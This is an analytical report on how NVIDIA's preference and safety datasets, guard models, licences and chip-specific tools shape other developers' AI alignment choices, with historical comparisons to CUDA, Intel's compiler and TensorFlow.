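Many developers would agree with most of this list but might object to including profanity alongside violence. About twelve people applied the list to examples, a much smaller group than HelpSteer's annotators. All lived in the United States, and eight had a background in creative writing. At least three of them judged each example, and they agreed about 74% of the time. They could mark uncertain cases as "Needs Caution", which lets developers decide whether to allow or block them.

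The annotators had labelled whole conversations, so an unsafe label could mean a dangerous question, a dangerous answer or both. NVIDIA had three language models vote on whether the answers in these conversations were harmful. It chose these models partly because their labels matched those of WildGuard, a guard model from Ai2 that NVIDIA couldn't use directly for licensing reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 had generated 85% of WildGuard's training data, so OpenAI's idea of harm may have influenced NVIDIA's dataset even though NVIDIA avoided using OpenAI's models.

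The models' votes made a large difference. Ghosh and colleagues measured guard models with the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most unsafe material and rarely flags safe material. In one version of their guard model, AegisGuard, removing the votes reduced the average score from 0.787 to 0.653.

Guard models also score very differently depending on who wrote the test. The table shows F1 scores for spotting harmful prompts.

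| Guard model | OpenAI's test | WildGuard's test | Aegis 2.0's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.789 | 0.121 | 0.378 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.819 |
| AegisGuard | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.868 |

WildGuard and AegisGuard each score best on the test their own makers created. A developer who picked a guard model by its score on Aegis 2.0 would partly be choosing the one whose labels most often matched those of NVIDIA's annotators.

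### How one set of judgements reached nine languages

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) extended the English data to eight more languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, without using labelers from the countries where they are spoken. A language model first picked out the examples tied to a particular culture. Another rewrote them for the new audience, for instance by replacing a joke about one religious group with a joke about another. Google Translate then translated everything. The resulting dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including synthetic attempts to get around a model's rules.

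To catch errors, the team had four language models vote on whether each rewritten example was safe, and kept the example only if the result matched the original English label. This filter would also have discarded a remark that is harmless in the United States but inflammatory in India if the models correctly voted it unsafe, although a guard model for India needs such examples. One of the four models was an earlier NVIDIA guard model trained on the English data.

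The rewriting helped. A guard model trained on the rewritten data averaged 82.8 across several multilingual tests, compared with 81.7 for one trained on plain translations. But most of what the model learned about harm in Thai or Arabic still comes from American annotators and language models.

NVIDIA's newest guard model gives developers more freedom to apply their own definitions of harm. The model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), keeps the Aegis categories and adds one for economic harm, such as predatory lending. Developers can also supply a written policy, so a games company could allow swearing and a bank could block investment tips. With such policies the model scored 0.85, slightly ahead of the best rival's 0.83. On ordinary text it came second to Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.85 against 0.89 for prompts. Singh and colleagues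 note that there is no common standard for categories of harm, and warn that their model may block some topics or communities too often while missing harm expressed in less common dialects.

NVIDIA built this guard model on Google's Gemma 3 and trained it partly on reasoning generated by Alibaba's Qwen, so all three companies contributed to its judgement. An earlier NVIDIA guard model has the same mix of sources, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026).

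### Filtering a model instead of training it

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's free toolkit, lets developers add a guard model to a chatbot. The toolkit can check a user's message before it reaches the chatbot and the reply before it reaches the user. Developers choose the checks, so they can use another company's guard model or write their own rules. Ghosh and colleagues note that such a system usually has to tell users why it blocked something. This is one reason they wanted named categories as well as a safe or unsafe label.

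A filter has practical advantages over further training. A company can change a filter's policy in an afternoon, and can filter a rented model that it couldn't retrain. But a filter can only pass or block what the main model writes, so it can't make the chatbot better at telling an anxious tenant how to find a locksmith. Anyone who downloads the main model can also run it without the filter, whereas the effects of training are stored in the model's weights. Training isn't secure either, since users can persuade an aligned model to break its rules, and anyone with the weights can try to remove those rules by training it further.

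False alarms are a bigger problem than the scores suggest, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are unsafe, and a filter catches 85 of them. If it also blocks 3% of the harmless requests, that adds 2,997 false alarms, so about 97% of its blocks are mistakes. Singh and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 3% on harmless pictures and documents. Forms and scanned pages, which make up most of what a hospital or an insurer handles, caused the most trouble because they can look like private records.

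Filters can also influence training. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA wrote a policy for responding to unsafe requests, generated example answers that followed it, and removed any that a guard model flagged. A mistake in the guard model can therefore become part of the main model's behaviour, and switching off the guard model later won't correct it.

### Who uses the data

Researchers who build reward models are the clearest users of HelpSteer3. *AdaJudge* (2026) trained all its reward models on HelpSteer3, starting from models by Microsoft and Alibaba. *ReflectRM* (2026) used it as the main training set but also tried its method on Skywork data. *EnGRICH* (2026) took 20% of one training mixture from it. These are research projects, so they show that the data is popular with specialists, but not that its judgements have reached many ordinary users.

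Some researchers also use the data to define what they are measuring. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) measures helpfulness with reward models trained on the original HelpSteer. In that study, "helpful" largely means what about 200 annotators working for NVIDIA in 2023 considered helpful.

The evidence on complete language models is more mixed. Lambert told Interconnects that Ai2 looks at NVIDIA's post-training data when it reworks its recipe, but that doesn't show that Ai2 uses the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives firmer evidence from midtraining, the stage between learning from bulk text and post-training. NVIDIA's synthetic questions and answers made up 5% of the midtraining mixture, and reasoning written by its Llama Nemotron models made up another 1.25%. Ai2 filtered or lightly altered both before using them.

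Data also flows from Ai2 to NVIDIA. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 302,000 examples in Olmo 3's post-training data from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that Ai2 released. NVIDIA took HelpSteer3's general and scientific prompts from the same collection. The two organisations' models may have similar gaps because both learned from the same users' questions.

Two European-language projects depend more heavily on NVIDIA, an American company, even though they aim at "sovereign" AI, which a country or region can control for itself. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), NVIDIA datasets supply at least 23% of the pretraining mixture. Most of that is computer code, but nearly 6% of the whole mixture consists of worked answers in the style of SFT data. *EngGPT2* (2026) also trained on this collection of worked answers, which NVIDIA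 generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models from China.

How much this matters for alignment depends on the dataset's subject. A model learns little from correct proofs or working programs about whether to help a stranger with a lock, but it can pick up an author's tone and assumptions from general questions and answers. The explicit judgements about harm are in the Aegis datasets, and so far the best evidence of their influence is in NVIDIA's own guard models.

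Some alignment research also uses NVIDIA's data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained every model family in its experiments on the same 200,000 NVIDIA conversations, half of them ordinary chat, to turn the models into assistants. Using the same data makes the comparison between models fair, but it also means the study couldn't show whether its method works only with models trained on NVIDIA's style of answer.

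### Are the alternatives any better?

Anthropic's 2022 dataset, HH-RLHF, is the best-known alternative from outside the chip makers. It contains more than 160,000 comparisons of model answers, and its licence also allows commercial use. Unlike HelpSteer, it deliberately includes attempts to get harmful help, so it contains judgements about when to refuse. But Wang and colleagues object that the answers came from weak early models and that the crowd workers who judged them had limited supervision.

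NVIDIA tested the difference by training the same Llama 3 70B base model on each dataset. The model scored 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 and 73.9% with HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2 also led on safety questions, by 92.8% to 81.2%, which surprised Wang and colleagues because they hadn't designed it for safety. The comparison favours NVIDIA somewhat, since it chose the combination of ratings that did best on this test. But if dropping the other ratings lowers the score by about one point, as it did with the larger model, that choice explains little of the 15-point lead.

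This result also limits the earlier conclusion about Meta. Preference data seems to change an already aligned model's safety judgements only slightly, but the choice of data matters much more when developers start from a base model.

UltraFeedback, from 2023, uses GPT-4 instead of people to judge answers. This is cheap, but GPT-4 picked the right answer only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench and tends to favour answers that resemble its own. OpenAI's terms may also prevent companies from using such data to build competing models. HelpSteer3's advantage over HH-RLHF is mostly quality, while its advantages over UltraFeedback are human judgement and a licence that permits commercial use.

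The older datasets are not fully independent alternatives to NVIDIA's either. NVIDIA took some of the prompts in Aegis 2.0 from HH-RLHF and used HH-RLHF to train the model that filled in the earlier parts of HelpSteer2's longer conversations.

### The cost of sharing the same data

If one good dataset replaced ten mediocre ones, the average reward model would improve, but more reward models would share the same mistakes. Suppose five companies each use a reward model that misses 10% of bad answers. If the models' mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same bad answer only once in 100,000 cases. If they all learned the same mistakes from the same data, this will happen once in ten cases. Real cases will fall somewhere in between, because the companies start from different models and add their own data.

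Legal questions show how a gap in a dataset might spread to models trained on it, and how developers can fill it. HelpSteer3's annotators skipped requests for legal advice. In October 2026, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reported that general-purpose reward models did poorly at judging legal answers. The paper did not trace this to HelpSteer3, and many of those models would have struggled with law anyway. It also introduced about 39,000 legal comparisons, mostly built from exam questions, and new reward models trained on them. A team that knows what a dataset leaves out can fill the gap, and NVIDIA's published instructions make that much easier.

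Gaps are harder to notice when researchers train and test a model on the same dataset. *EnGRICH* trains on HelpSteer3 and uses it as one of seven tests, and *Judging the Justification* also trains and tests on it. Both keep the test questions separate and include tests from other sources, which is good practice. But a high score on the HelpSteer3 questions shows only that a model agrees with NVIDIA's annotators, so it can't reveal a mistake they shared or a kind of request they all had to skip.

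## How hard is it to leave one chip maker's tools?

Preference data such as HelpSteer3 works with any company's chips, but other parts of an alignment pipeline are harder to move. The table lists the layers roughly from easiest to hardest to move for a team leaving NVIDIA's chips.

| Layer | On another company's chips | Main tie |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Work unchanged | None for most post-training data; legal for pretraining data |
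| Model weights | Work if the software there supports the model's design | Technical, sometimes legal |
| Training recipes | Method and most settings carry over | Habit |
| Library code | Mostly runs, with some features missing | Technical |
| Kernels (small programs that run one operation on a chip) | Someone has to rewrite them | Technical |
| Number formats such as NVFP4 | Need conversion, or run more slowly | Technical |
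| NIM, NVIDIA's packaged deployment service | NVIDIA lists only its own chips | Technical and commercial |

### Data, weights and recipes

NVIDIA publishes about 50 post-training datasets under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use and resell the material if they credit the source. But according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), developers may use its main pretraining collections only to train their own systems and may not pass them on. NVIDIA can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which developers have 14 days to delete every copy. These terms make developers depend on NVIDIA's continued permission, but don't tie them to its chips.

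One chip maker can also build on another's model weights. In October 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, a small model for voice assistants and game characters, which it made by post-training Google's Gemma 4 (NVIDIA, 2026). Developers can likewise move an NVIDIA model to another company's chips if the software for those chips can run it.

Running the larger Nemotron models with other tools can take some work, because their unusual design combines attention, the standard way for a model to relate words to one another, with Mamba-2, a mechanism that needs less computation. NVIDIA has published one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, in the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. Volunteers and other companies have converted most of the rest. Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt* covers a much larger model, with 74 billion parameters, which NVIDIA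 compressed to 23.6 gigabytes. Unsloth's desktop app runs it on Mac, Windows and Linux. But using llama.cpp directly requires a special build, and Unsloth's instructions for that cover only Linux with CUDA.

A training recipe is easier to move to another maker's chips than the code that carries it out. A learning rate or a number of answers per prompt means the same thing on any chip, though settings that depend on memory may need adjusting. In its guide to running the post-training library verl, AMD says the only difference from running on CUDA is one instruction that tells the program which GPUs to use.

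### Post-training on AMD's chips

AMD has tested that claim by training the same small models with the same settings on its own chips and NVIDIA's. The table combines those results with a later AMD comparison from August 2026, which used newer chips and reported only speed. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model and method | Chips compared | AMD's speed advantage | Score on NVIDIA | Score on AMD |
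|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, PPO | H100, MI300X | 57% | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, PPO | H100, MI300X | 37% | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | H100, MI300X | 12% | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, GRPO | H100, MI300X | 11% | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, PPO | B300, MI355X | 3% | – | – |
| Qwen2 7B, GRPO | B300, MI355X | 7% | – | – |

AMD ran these tests itself and chose what to compare, so the speeds are probably close to a best case. The results still show that post-training on AMD's chips is practical, at least for small models.

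The 3.9-point drop in the third row is a reason for caution. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of problems alone. The drop is more than twice that. It could still come from randomness in training, since two runs on the same chip also differ, and the other three comparisons show no consistent loss. AMD called the accuracy comparable, but a team moving its own recipe would want to repeat the run before agreeing.

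More recent results are reassuring. In *veRL on AMD*, Yang, Bing and colleagues (2026) used 32 AMD chips to repeat an experiment that verl's developers had run on NVIDIA's H20. Their peak accuracy on maths problems was 0.34, compared with 0.33 in the original. They also describe a ready-made software package that includes everything verl needs, so users no longer have to find compatible versions of a dozen programs.

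Missing features are now a bigger obstacle than speed, though the list keeps changing. In May 2026, *Getting started with AMD ROCm* (Lu, Kou and Yang, 2026) listed support for SGLang, a program for fast text generation, as still in progress. SGLang worked by September, but Yang and colleagues still listed text generation with 4-bit numbers as future work and said that verl's automatic tests covered AMD's chips less fully than other hardware.

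LMSYS's *ROCm Support for Miles* (2026) describes a similar situation for Miles, another free library for reinforcement learning. In March, GRPO and the main ways of dividing a model between chips worked on AMD, but six features did not, including Rollout Routing Replay. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them may send the same word through different parts of the network. Replay makes them use the same parts, which keeps training stable. Its absence might matter to someone training a model like Nemotron 3, but not an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. By July, vLLM's *vime + ROCm* (2026) had announced support for a third library on AMD's chips, with AMD's engineers contributing the fixes.

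All of AMD's examples train on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Its guide to "reinforcement learning from human feedback" uses the GSM8K maths problems and no human feedback. Training with a reward model should work in much the same way, but a team that wants to teach a model when to refuse would be trying something AMD hasn't demonstrated. The lack of an example hardly matters for DPO, which is simple, but it could add weeks to the work on a complicated RLHF pipeline.

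These results can't be extended to Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips, for which there are far fewer direct comparisons. AMD designed its programming system, ROCm, to resemble CUDA, so closely that verl's log on an AMD chip still contains the line "Capturing CUDA graphs". The other three companies' chips need different compilers and kernels, so moving to them probably takes more work. Some software does run on more than one company's chips. For example, AMD publishes training speeds on its chips for MaxText, a library that Google developed.

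### Kernels, number formats and packaged services

Kernels written in CUDA don't run on AMD's chips, so AMD has written its own for common operations such as attention. Most users never notice the difference, but a lab that has written custom CUDA kernels for an unusual model has to rewrite them or accept a slower program.

NVIDIA's open code is helping AMD attract NVIDIA's customers. NVIDIA released its Megatron software for free, and both verl and Miles can use it to train models on AMD's chips.

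NVFP4 is a stronger tie. It stores each number in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which comes to about 4.5 bits each. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 560.5 billion parameters, so if all of them were in NVFP4 the weights would take up

$$560.5 \times \frac{4.5}{8} \approx 315 \text{ gigabytes}$$

NVIDIA also publishes a 16-bit version that runs on a wider range of chips, but it needs 1,121 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as the NVFP4 version. A team that can't use NVFP4 has to either provide that memory or convert the model to another compact format.

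AMD's counterpart, MXFP4, has one scaling factor for every 32 numbers, which must be a power of two. AMD has used it to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Converting from NVFP4 to MXFP4 rounds the weights differently, so the two versions won't always give the same answer. Most answers would barely change, but a small shift might change the response to the locked-out tenant's question from a helpful answer to a refusal.

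Leaving can also mean giving up speed. VentureBeat reported that Nemotron 3 Super ran four times as fast on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips as 8-bit models did on the previous generation. Some of that speedup comes from Blackwell being a newer chip, and a rival's new chip would also bring gains.

NIM is the layer most closely tied to NVIDIA. It packages a model with the software to run it, and costs $4,500 per GPU per year on a company's own machines. NVIDIA's catalogue lists only NVIDIA chips as supported hardware for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. But applications call NIM through the interface OpenAI uses, which vLLM also offers. A company with 16 GPUs could replace NIM with vLLM, keep its NVIDIA chips and save $72,000 a year, if it could manage without NVIDIA's support.

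Packaging can also change the legal terms. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* puts downloads of a model by the Chinese company Z.ai under an NVIDIA agreement and lists the very permissive MIT License only as additional information. The NVIDIA agreement is permissive too, so users lose little in this case.

### How a safety rule entered NVIDIA's licence and lapsed

None of the main licences for NVIDIA's free material requires NVIDIA's chips. They differ more over what users may do to a model's safeguards.

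| Licence | Used for | Condition for passing copies on | What ends the user's rights | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | NeMo code | Include the licence and notices; mark changes | Suing over patents (ends the patent rights) | None |
| CC-BY-4.0 | Most post-training data | Credit the source; mark changes | Breaking the terms | None |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | Some older models | Include the licence and a credit to NVIDIA | Suing over patents or copyright; removing a guardrail without a similar one | Yes |
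| OpenMDW-1.1 | Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 | Include the licence and notices | Suing over patents or copyright, except in response to a lawsuit | None |

The Open Model License that NVIDIA (2024) introduced in June 2024 prohibited illegal surveillance and harassment but had no rule about guardrails. By April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) had added a rule that anyone who disabled or weakened a safety guardrail "contained in the Model" automatically lost the right to use the model. In October, NVIDIA (2025) relaxed the rule so that users lost their rights only if they removed a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

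Suppose a school for locksmiths trains a model to stop refusing questions about opening latches. The school might have lost its licence to use the model under the April text, but under the October text it could probably keep the licence by adding a guard model that blocked requests to plan a burglary. Neither text makes clear whether a tendency to refuse, learned in training, counts as a guardrail, though a cautious lawyer would have assumed that it did.

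The rule applied to Nemotron for less than two years. In December, NVIDIA (2025) wrote a separate licence for the Nemotron models that left out both the rule and the requirement to follow NVIDIA's terms on trustworthy AI. In April, NVIDIA (2026) left both out of a new general agreement as well. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, announced that NVIDIA would adopt its OpenMDW licence for future Nemotron models. OpenMDW lets people use the material "without restriction". Unsloth lists its conversion of the 74-billion-parameter Bolt model under the same licence, so a user can remove that model's safeguards without breaking the licence.

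The rule seems to have lapsed because NVIDIA wanted simpler licences. In the announcement, Briski spoke of "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models", and neither she nor the Linux Foundation mentioned guardrails. The Linux Foundation has also asked the Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as an open-source licence, to approve OpenMDW. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) affirms that the licence allows modification and doesn't discriminate between fields of use, as the Initiative requires. A ban on removing safeguards would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

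NVIDIA may have changed the terms for Nemotron 3 Super after releasing it. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the model came with the October licence, including the guardrail rule, but by August NVIDIA listed it under the Nemotron licence, which doesn't have that rule. If both the report and the listing are correct, NVIDIA dropped a safety condition from a model that companies were already using. The download page links to terms on NVIDIA's website instead of including a copy, so the company can change them without altering the model's files.

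The rule still applies in some cases. NVIDIA's Community Model License prohibits bypassing guardrails, and NVIDIA still lists its Isaac GR00T robot models under the Open Model License. NVIDIA's conditions no longer apply to Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, but the model is still subject to Google's policy on prohibited uses because NVIDIA built it on Gemma.

The rule may have given little protection. NVIDIA could hardly have detected a company that weakened a model privately, and a criminal wouldn't have worried about the licence. The rule would have mattered most to law-abiding companies, whose lawyers could use it to insist that engineers replace any safeguard they removed. Now that the rule is gone, those companies need another reason to replace safeguards.

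The newer licences are better for anyone worried about depending on NVIDIA. The old licence let NVIDIA change the terms to comply with new laws, and users had to accept the changes or stop using the model. The December licence is irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright. Two other model developers, Arcee AI and Poolside, have also released models under OpenMDW-1.1, so licences without a safety rule may be becoming normal.

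### What a move might cost

Suppose a small team post-trains a model every month on 64 NVIDIA GPUs for five days, at $3 per GPU-hour. Each run uses 7,680 GPU-hours and costs $23,040. The team is considering switching to a rival's chips. It expects to spend three engineer-months moving the code and one checking the results, at $25,000 per engineer-month. It also needs two trial runs on the new chips, because a single run might do well or badly by luck. Earlier runs on NVIDIA's chips can serve as the baseline.

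If $E$ is the cost of the engineers and $R$ the cost of a run, the share of each run's cost that the team must save to recover its money over the next twelve runs is

$$s = \frac{E + 2R}{12R}$$

The table compares this team with one whose runs are ten times as large. It uses the old price for the trial runs and assumes both teams need the same amount of engineering.

| | Small team | Large team |
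|---|---|---|
| Cost of one run | $23,040 | $230,400 |
| Engineers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Two trial runs | $46,080 | $460,800 |
| **Total cost of moving** | **$146,080** | **$560,800** |
| Saving needed per run | $12,173 | $46,733 |
| Saving as a share of the run's cost | 53% | 20% |

To break even, the small team has to cut its costs by more than half. Even if the new chips were 6.5% faster, as AMD found for GRPO in August, they would still have to rent for about $1.50 an hour instead of $3. The large team could break even at about $2.55 an hour. Its engineering might well cost more, but even if that cost doubled, the saving it needs would rise only to 24%.

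Ready-made software helps the small team most. If it cut the porting work from three months to two weeks, the required saving would fall from 53% to 30%. A company that also runs its model for many users could save on that computing too and might recover the cost much sooner.

Teams that switch tools are most likely to skimp on checking the model's behaviour. AMD's tests measured maths scores and speed, which wouldn't show whether a model had started refusing more legitimate questions. If the old model refuses 5% of them, a team would need to test each model on about 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. Someone also has to write those questions and decide which answers count as refusals. A team that skips this work might save a month's salary but not learn about a rise in refusals until customers complain.

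### Who is most bound

Of the four groups of users, companies that adapt an open model to their own business probably find it hardest to leave one chip maker's tools. They have few engineers who know the training software, and they train too little for savings on cheaper chips to quickly cover the cost of switching. They are also the most likely to want packaged services such as NIM. But a company that rents its model through another firm's service can usually switch to a competing service, whatever chips either one uses.

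Frontier labs may have more code to rewrite than anyone, but they also have the staff to do it and could save far more money by switching. Academic researchers mostly use standard PyTorch code, which is easy to move to other chips, though many have to use whatever chips their university or a donor provides. Smaller model developers fall between these two groups.

Changing chips can also change which techniques are practical. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. If everything stays in the chips' own memory, that cuts the minimum for training a 70-billion-parameter model from 32 chips to 14 with PPO, and from 16 to 7 with DPO. GRPO needs 8, so it fits on a single eight-GPU machine. A laboratory that chose DPO because it was short of memory might reconsider after switching.

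But depending on NVIDIA's chips is largely separate from depending on its alignment choices, because the weights and preference data that carry those choices are among the easiest things to move to other hardware. A bank that moves a Nemotron model to AMD's chips also keeps NVIDIA's decisions about which borderline requests the model should refuse. To change those decisions, the bank has to retrain the model or add its own filter, and it could do either while keeping its NVIDIA chips.

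## What happened with vendor-supplied tools in earlier computing markets

A bank can change the alignment choices it inherits from NVIDIA, but many companies may never do so. Older tools from NVIDIA, Intel, Google and Microsoft give some idea of how long inherited choices last and what makes developers drop them. None of these tools involved alignment, but in each case a large vendor supplied a free or cheap tool that many developers came to use without much thought.

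### CUDA and cuDNN

NVIDIA released CUDA to the public in February 2007. It was free but ran only on NVIDIA's GPUs. Brook, an earlier programming language from Stanford, worked on GPUs from both NVIDIA and its rival ATI. Ian Buck, who had worked on Brook as a student, moved to NVIDIA and helped create CUDA.

NVIDIA put a lot of effort into getting universities to teach CUDA. In spring 2007 its chief scientist, David Kirk, who had introduced Catanzaro to CUDA, taught a course on it at the University of Illinois with Wen-mei Hwu. Hwu taught CUDA even though his professorship was named after the founder of AMD, which had just bought ATI. Kirk told Petersen (2007), in *Illinois and NVIDIA prepare students for parallel computing revolution*, that most universities treated parallel programming, in which many processors share one task, as an optional graduate subject. By November more than 20 universities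 had adopted CUDA, according to *Nvidia CUDA Helps Bring Parallel Programming to the Classroom* (Nagel, 2007).

In June 2008 NVIDIA named the University of Illinois its first "CUDA Center of Excellence" and gave it $500,000 (NVIDIA, 2008). It had already donated 64 GPUs for a computing cluster worth $800,000. To receive the title, a university had to teach a CUDA class and use CUDA in its research. Two years later NVIDIA reported that more than 350 universities were teaching CUDA and more than 100,000 programmers were writing software for GPUs (NVIDIA, 2010). It was also giving teaching centres textbooks, software licences and GPUs for their computer labs.

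Machine learning was not the main purpose. Catanzaro told Interconnects that when he presented his GPU work at a leading machine-learning conference in 2008, other researchers asked him why he was there. (His figure of 200 times faster overstated the GPU's advantage because he compared it with single-threaded code on an ordinary processor.) He spent several years trying to interest NVIDIA in machine learning. When deep learning took off, the company decided to turn libraries he had written into a product.

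*cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes Nvidia's software library of the same name. Networks that recognise images spend most of their time on convolution, which means sliding small filters across a picture. Free frameworks such as Caffe, Torch and Theano each had their own GPU code for this, and somebody had to retune it for every new generation of chips. cuDNN gave them all one tuned version. In Caffe, an installation option made cuDNN the default, and training ran 1.36 times as fast without users having to change their models. If cuDNN lacked a function, Caffe used its own code.

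cuDNN wasn't always the fastest choice. Its speed ranged from 0.8 to 2.25 times that of cuda-convnet2, free code by Alex Krizhevsky, one of the creators of AlexNet. But Krizhevsky's code slowed down when it processed few images at a time, and a company with a paid team was more likely to keep its library up to date. Frameworks that adopted cuDNN also adopted its compromises. Chetlur and colleagues had rejected a convolution method based on Fourier transforms because it needed too much memory, although they agreed that it was sometimes useful.

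Rival chip makers lost the most from this arrangement. Chetlur and colleagues compared cuDNN to BLAS, a set of standard routines for matrix arithmetic that anyone can implement, and noted that others could write similar routines for other chips. AMD did so about three years later, but by then the main frameworks already worked best on NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenCL, an open alternative to CUDA that dates from 2008, never caught on in deep learning, although both AMD and NVIDIA supported it. Even a tool that runs on every chip needs well-tuned code and people who know how to use it, and NVIDIA had spent years paying for both.

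### Intel's compiler

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor. Intel charged for its compiler, but Agner Fog, a Danish computer scientist who tests compilers, thought the price was too low to make it a profitable business. He concluded in *Intel's "cripple AMD" function* (2009) that Intel sold the compiler to support its processors. Many programmers considered the compiler the best available, and Intel's math libraries often had no good substitute.

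Programs built with Intel's compiler ran slower than necessary on other companies' chips. The compiler put several versions of the same code into a program, because newer processors have instructions for handling several numbers at once that older ones lack. When the program ran, a small routine called a dispatcher chose which version to use. It checked which instructions the processor supported, but it also checked the manufacturer's name. If the name wasn't "GenuineIntel", the dispatcher usually chose the slowest version, even on a chip that could run the fastest.

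The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said Intel changed its compiler in 2003, shortly before AMD released Opteron, a processor that matched or beat Intel's in some parts of the market. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), the software companies that used the compiler didn't know about the change, and their customers blamed AMD's chips for the poor performance. Several organisations then built standard speed tests with Intel's compiler, so the published comparisons also favoured Intel.

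Fog complained to Intel in January 2007. Intel's engineers replied that the compiler used faster code only on processors they had been able to check, because this was safer for customers. The policy would have been reasonable if Intel had applied it to its own chips, but Fog found that programs built with an old version of the compiler still ran the faster code on Intel's newest processors. Intel had numbered these processors so that old software would identify them as models it already supported.

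Fog posted later findings under his forum name in *Intel's "cripple AMD" function* (agner, 2019). The clearest test used a processor from VIA, a small Taiwanese company, because its chips let users change the manufacturer's name. Software built with Intel's tools ran faster on the same chip when the name was changed to "GenuineIntel". A similar trick sped up popular mathematics programs, including Matlab. Fog also found Intel's biased dispatcher inside a library that AMD had published, so AMD had been slowing down its own customers' software, perhaps without realising it.

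The FTC filed its complaint in December 2009 and at first wanted Intel to give customers an unbiased compiler at no charge. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 29 October 2010 required much less:

- Intel had to warn customers clearly that its compiler might not optimise equally well for other companies' processors.
- It could not misrepresent how well the compiler worked on those processors, and it needed proof for any claim that its compiler was as fast as a competitor's or faster.
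- It had to set aside up to $10 million for customers who had relied on its statements and wanted to rebuild their software with another company's compiler.

The order also banned Intel from changing the design of its processors and graphics chips in ways that slowed rivals' products without benefiting its own. This ban did not cover compilers. Intel did not admit breaking the law, and the order expired after ten years.

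The warnings didn't remove the bias, which Fog still found in the compiler Intel was selling in 2019. The following year, an update to Intel's mathematics library disabled a setting that owners of AMD computers had used to get round the problem. Fog didn't report a real improvement until August 2022, after Intel had moved to a new, free compiler built on the open-source project Clang. In his tests, it worked well on other companies' chips.

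By then the FTC's order was almost twelve years old. Fog guessed that Intel's reasons might include the cost of maintaining a separate compiler and the quality of the free ones. He also took the disappearance of Intel's warning as a hopeful sign. That is weak evidence because the order requiring the warning had already expired, but the expiry doesn't affect his speed tests. He remained unsure about some of Intel's libraries.

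### TensorFlow and PyTorch

Google released TensorFlow, its framework for building neural networks, as open source in November 2015. The next year it announced an accelerator of its own design, the TPU. TensorFlow also ran on NVIDIA's GPUs, and it soon became the most popular framework. Of all the free tools, it was probably the most likely to last on its maker's strength alone.

Researchers abandoned Google's TensorFlow within a few years. Horace He, a student who had interned on PyTorch, Meta's competing framework, counted the papers at major conferences that mentioned one framework or the other. He published the results in The Gradient as *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*. He left out papers by authors from Google or Facebook (as Meta was then called), since they would use their employer's tool. The table shows PyTorch's share of the remaining papers, calculated from his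 counts.

| Conference | Subject | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 41% | 69% |
| NAACL | Language | 26% | 76% |
| ACL | Language | 43% | 76% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 31% | 57% |
| ICML | Machine learning | 37% | 57% |
| **All five** | | **38%** | **67%** |

TensorFlow's total barely changed, from 278 papers to 285, while PyTorch's rose from 167 to 588. The counts don't track individual researchers, so they don't show whether PyTorch's new users had switched from TensorFlow or were newcomers who had never used it.

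One explanation for PyTorch's success over TensorFlow is that it was easier to use. It worked like ordinary Python, so researchers could pause a program at any line and look for the mistake. TensorFlow made them describe the whole calculation before running it, which made debugging harder, and Google kept replacing the commands that people had learned. Speed didn't decide the matter, because both frameworks handed most of the arithmetic to the same chip makers' libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN. Researchers could therefore switch to PyTorch without losing much speed, but they were still using NVIDIA's code underneath.

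Companies moved to PyTorch more slowly. In 2018 and 2019, TensorFlow still had slightly more new job advertisements than PyTorch, 1,541 against 1,437, and it had better tools for running models on phones and servers. He expected graduates to bring PyTorch with them to their employers. In December 2025, Reuters' *Google Challenges Nvidia by Adjusting Its TPUs to Meta's PyTorch* called PyTorch the most widely used AI framework in the world.

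Google then had to make its chips work with PyTorch. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to let developers run an existing PyTorch program on a TPU by changing one setting. A language model's attention mechanism works in parallel units called heads, and the paper notes that many developers fix the size of each head at 64 numbers, although current TPUs work best with 128 or 256. The figure of 64 was already in the first transformer, which Google's own researchers published in 2017, so developers can keep settings from an earlier period even after they change frameworks.

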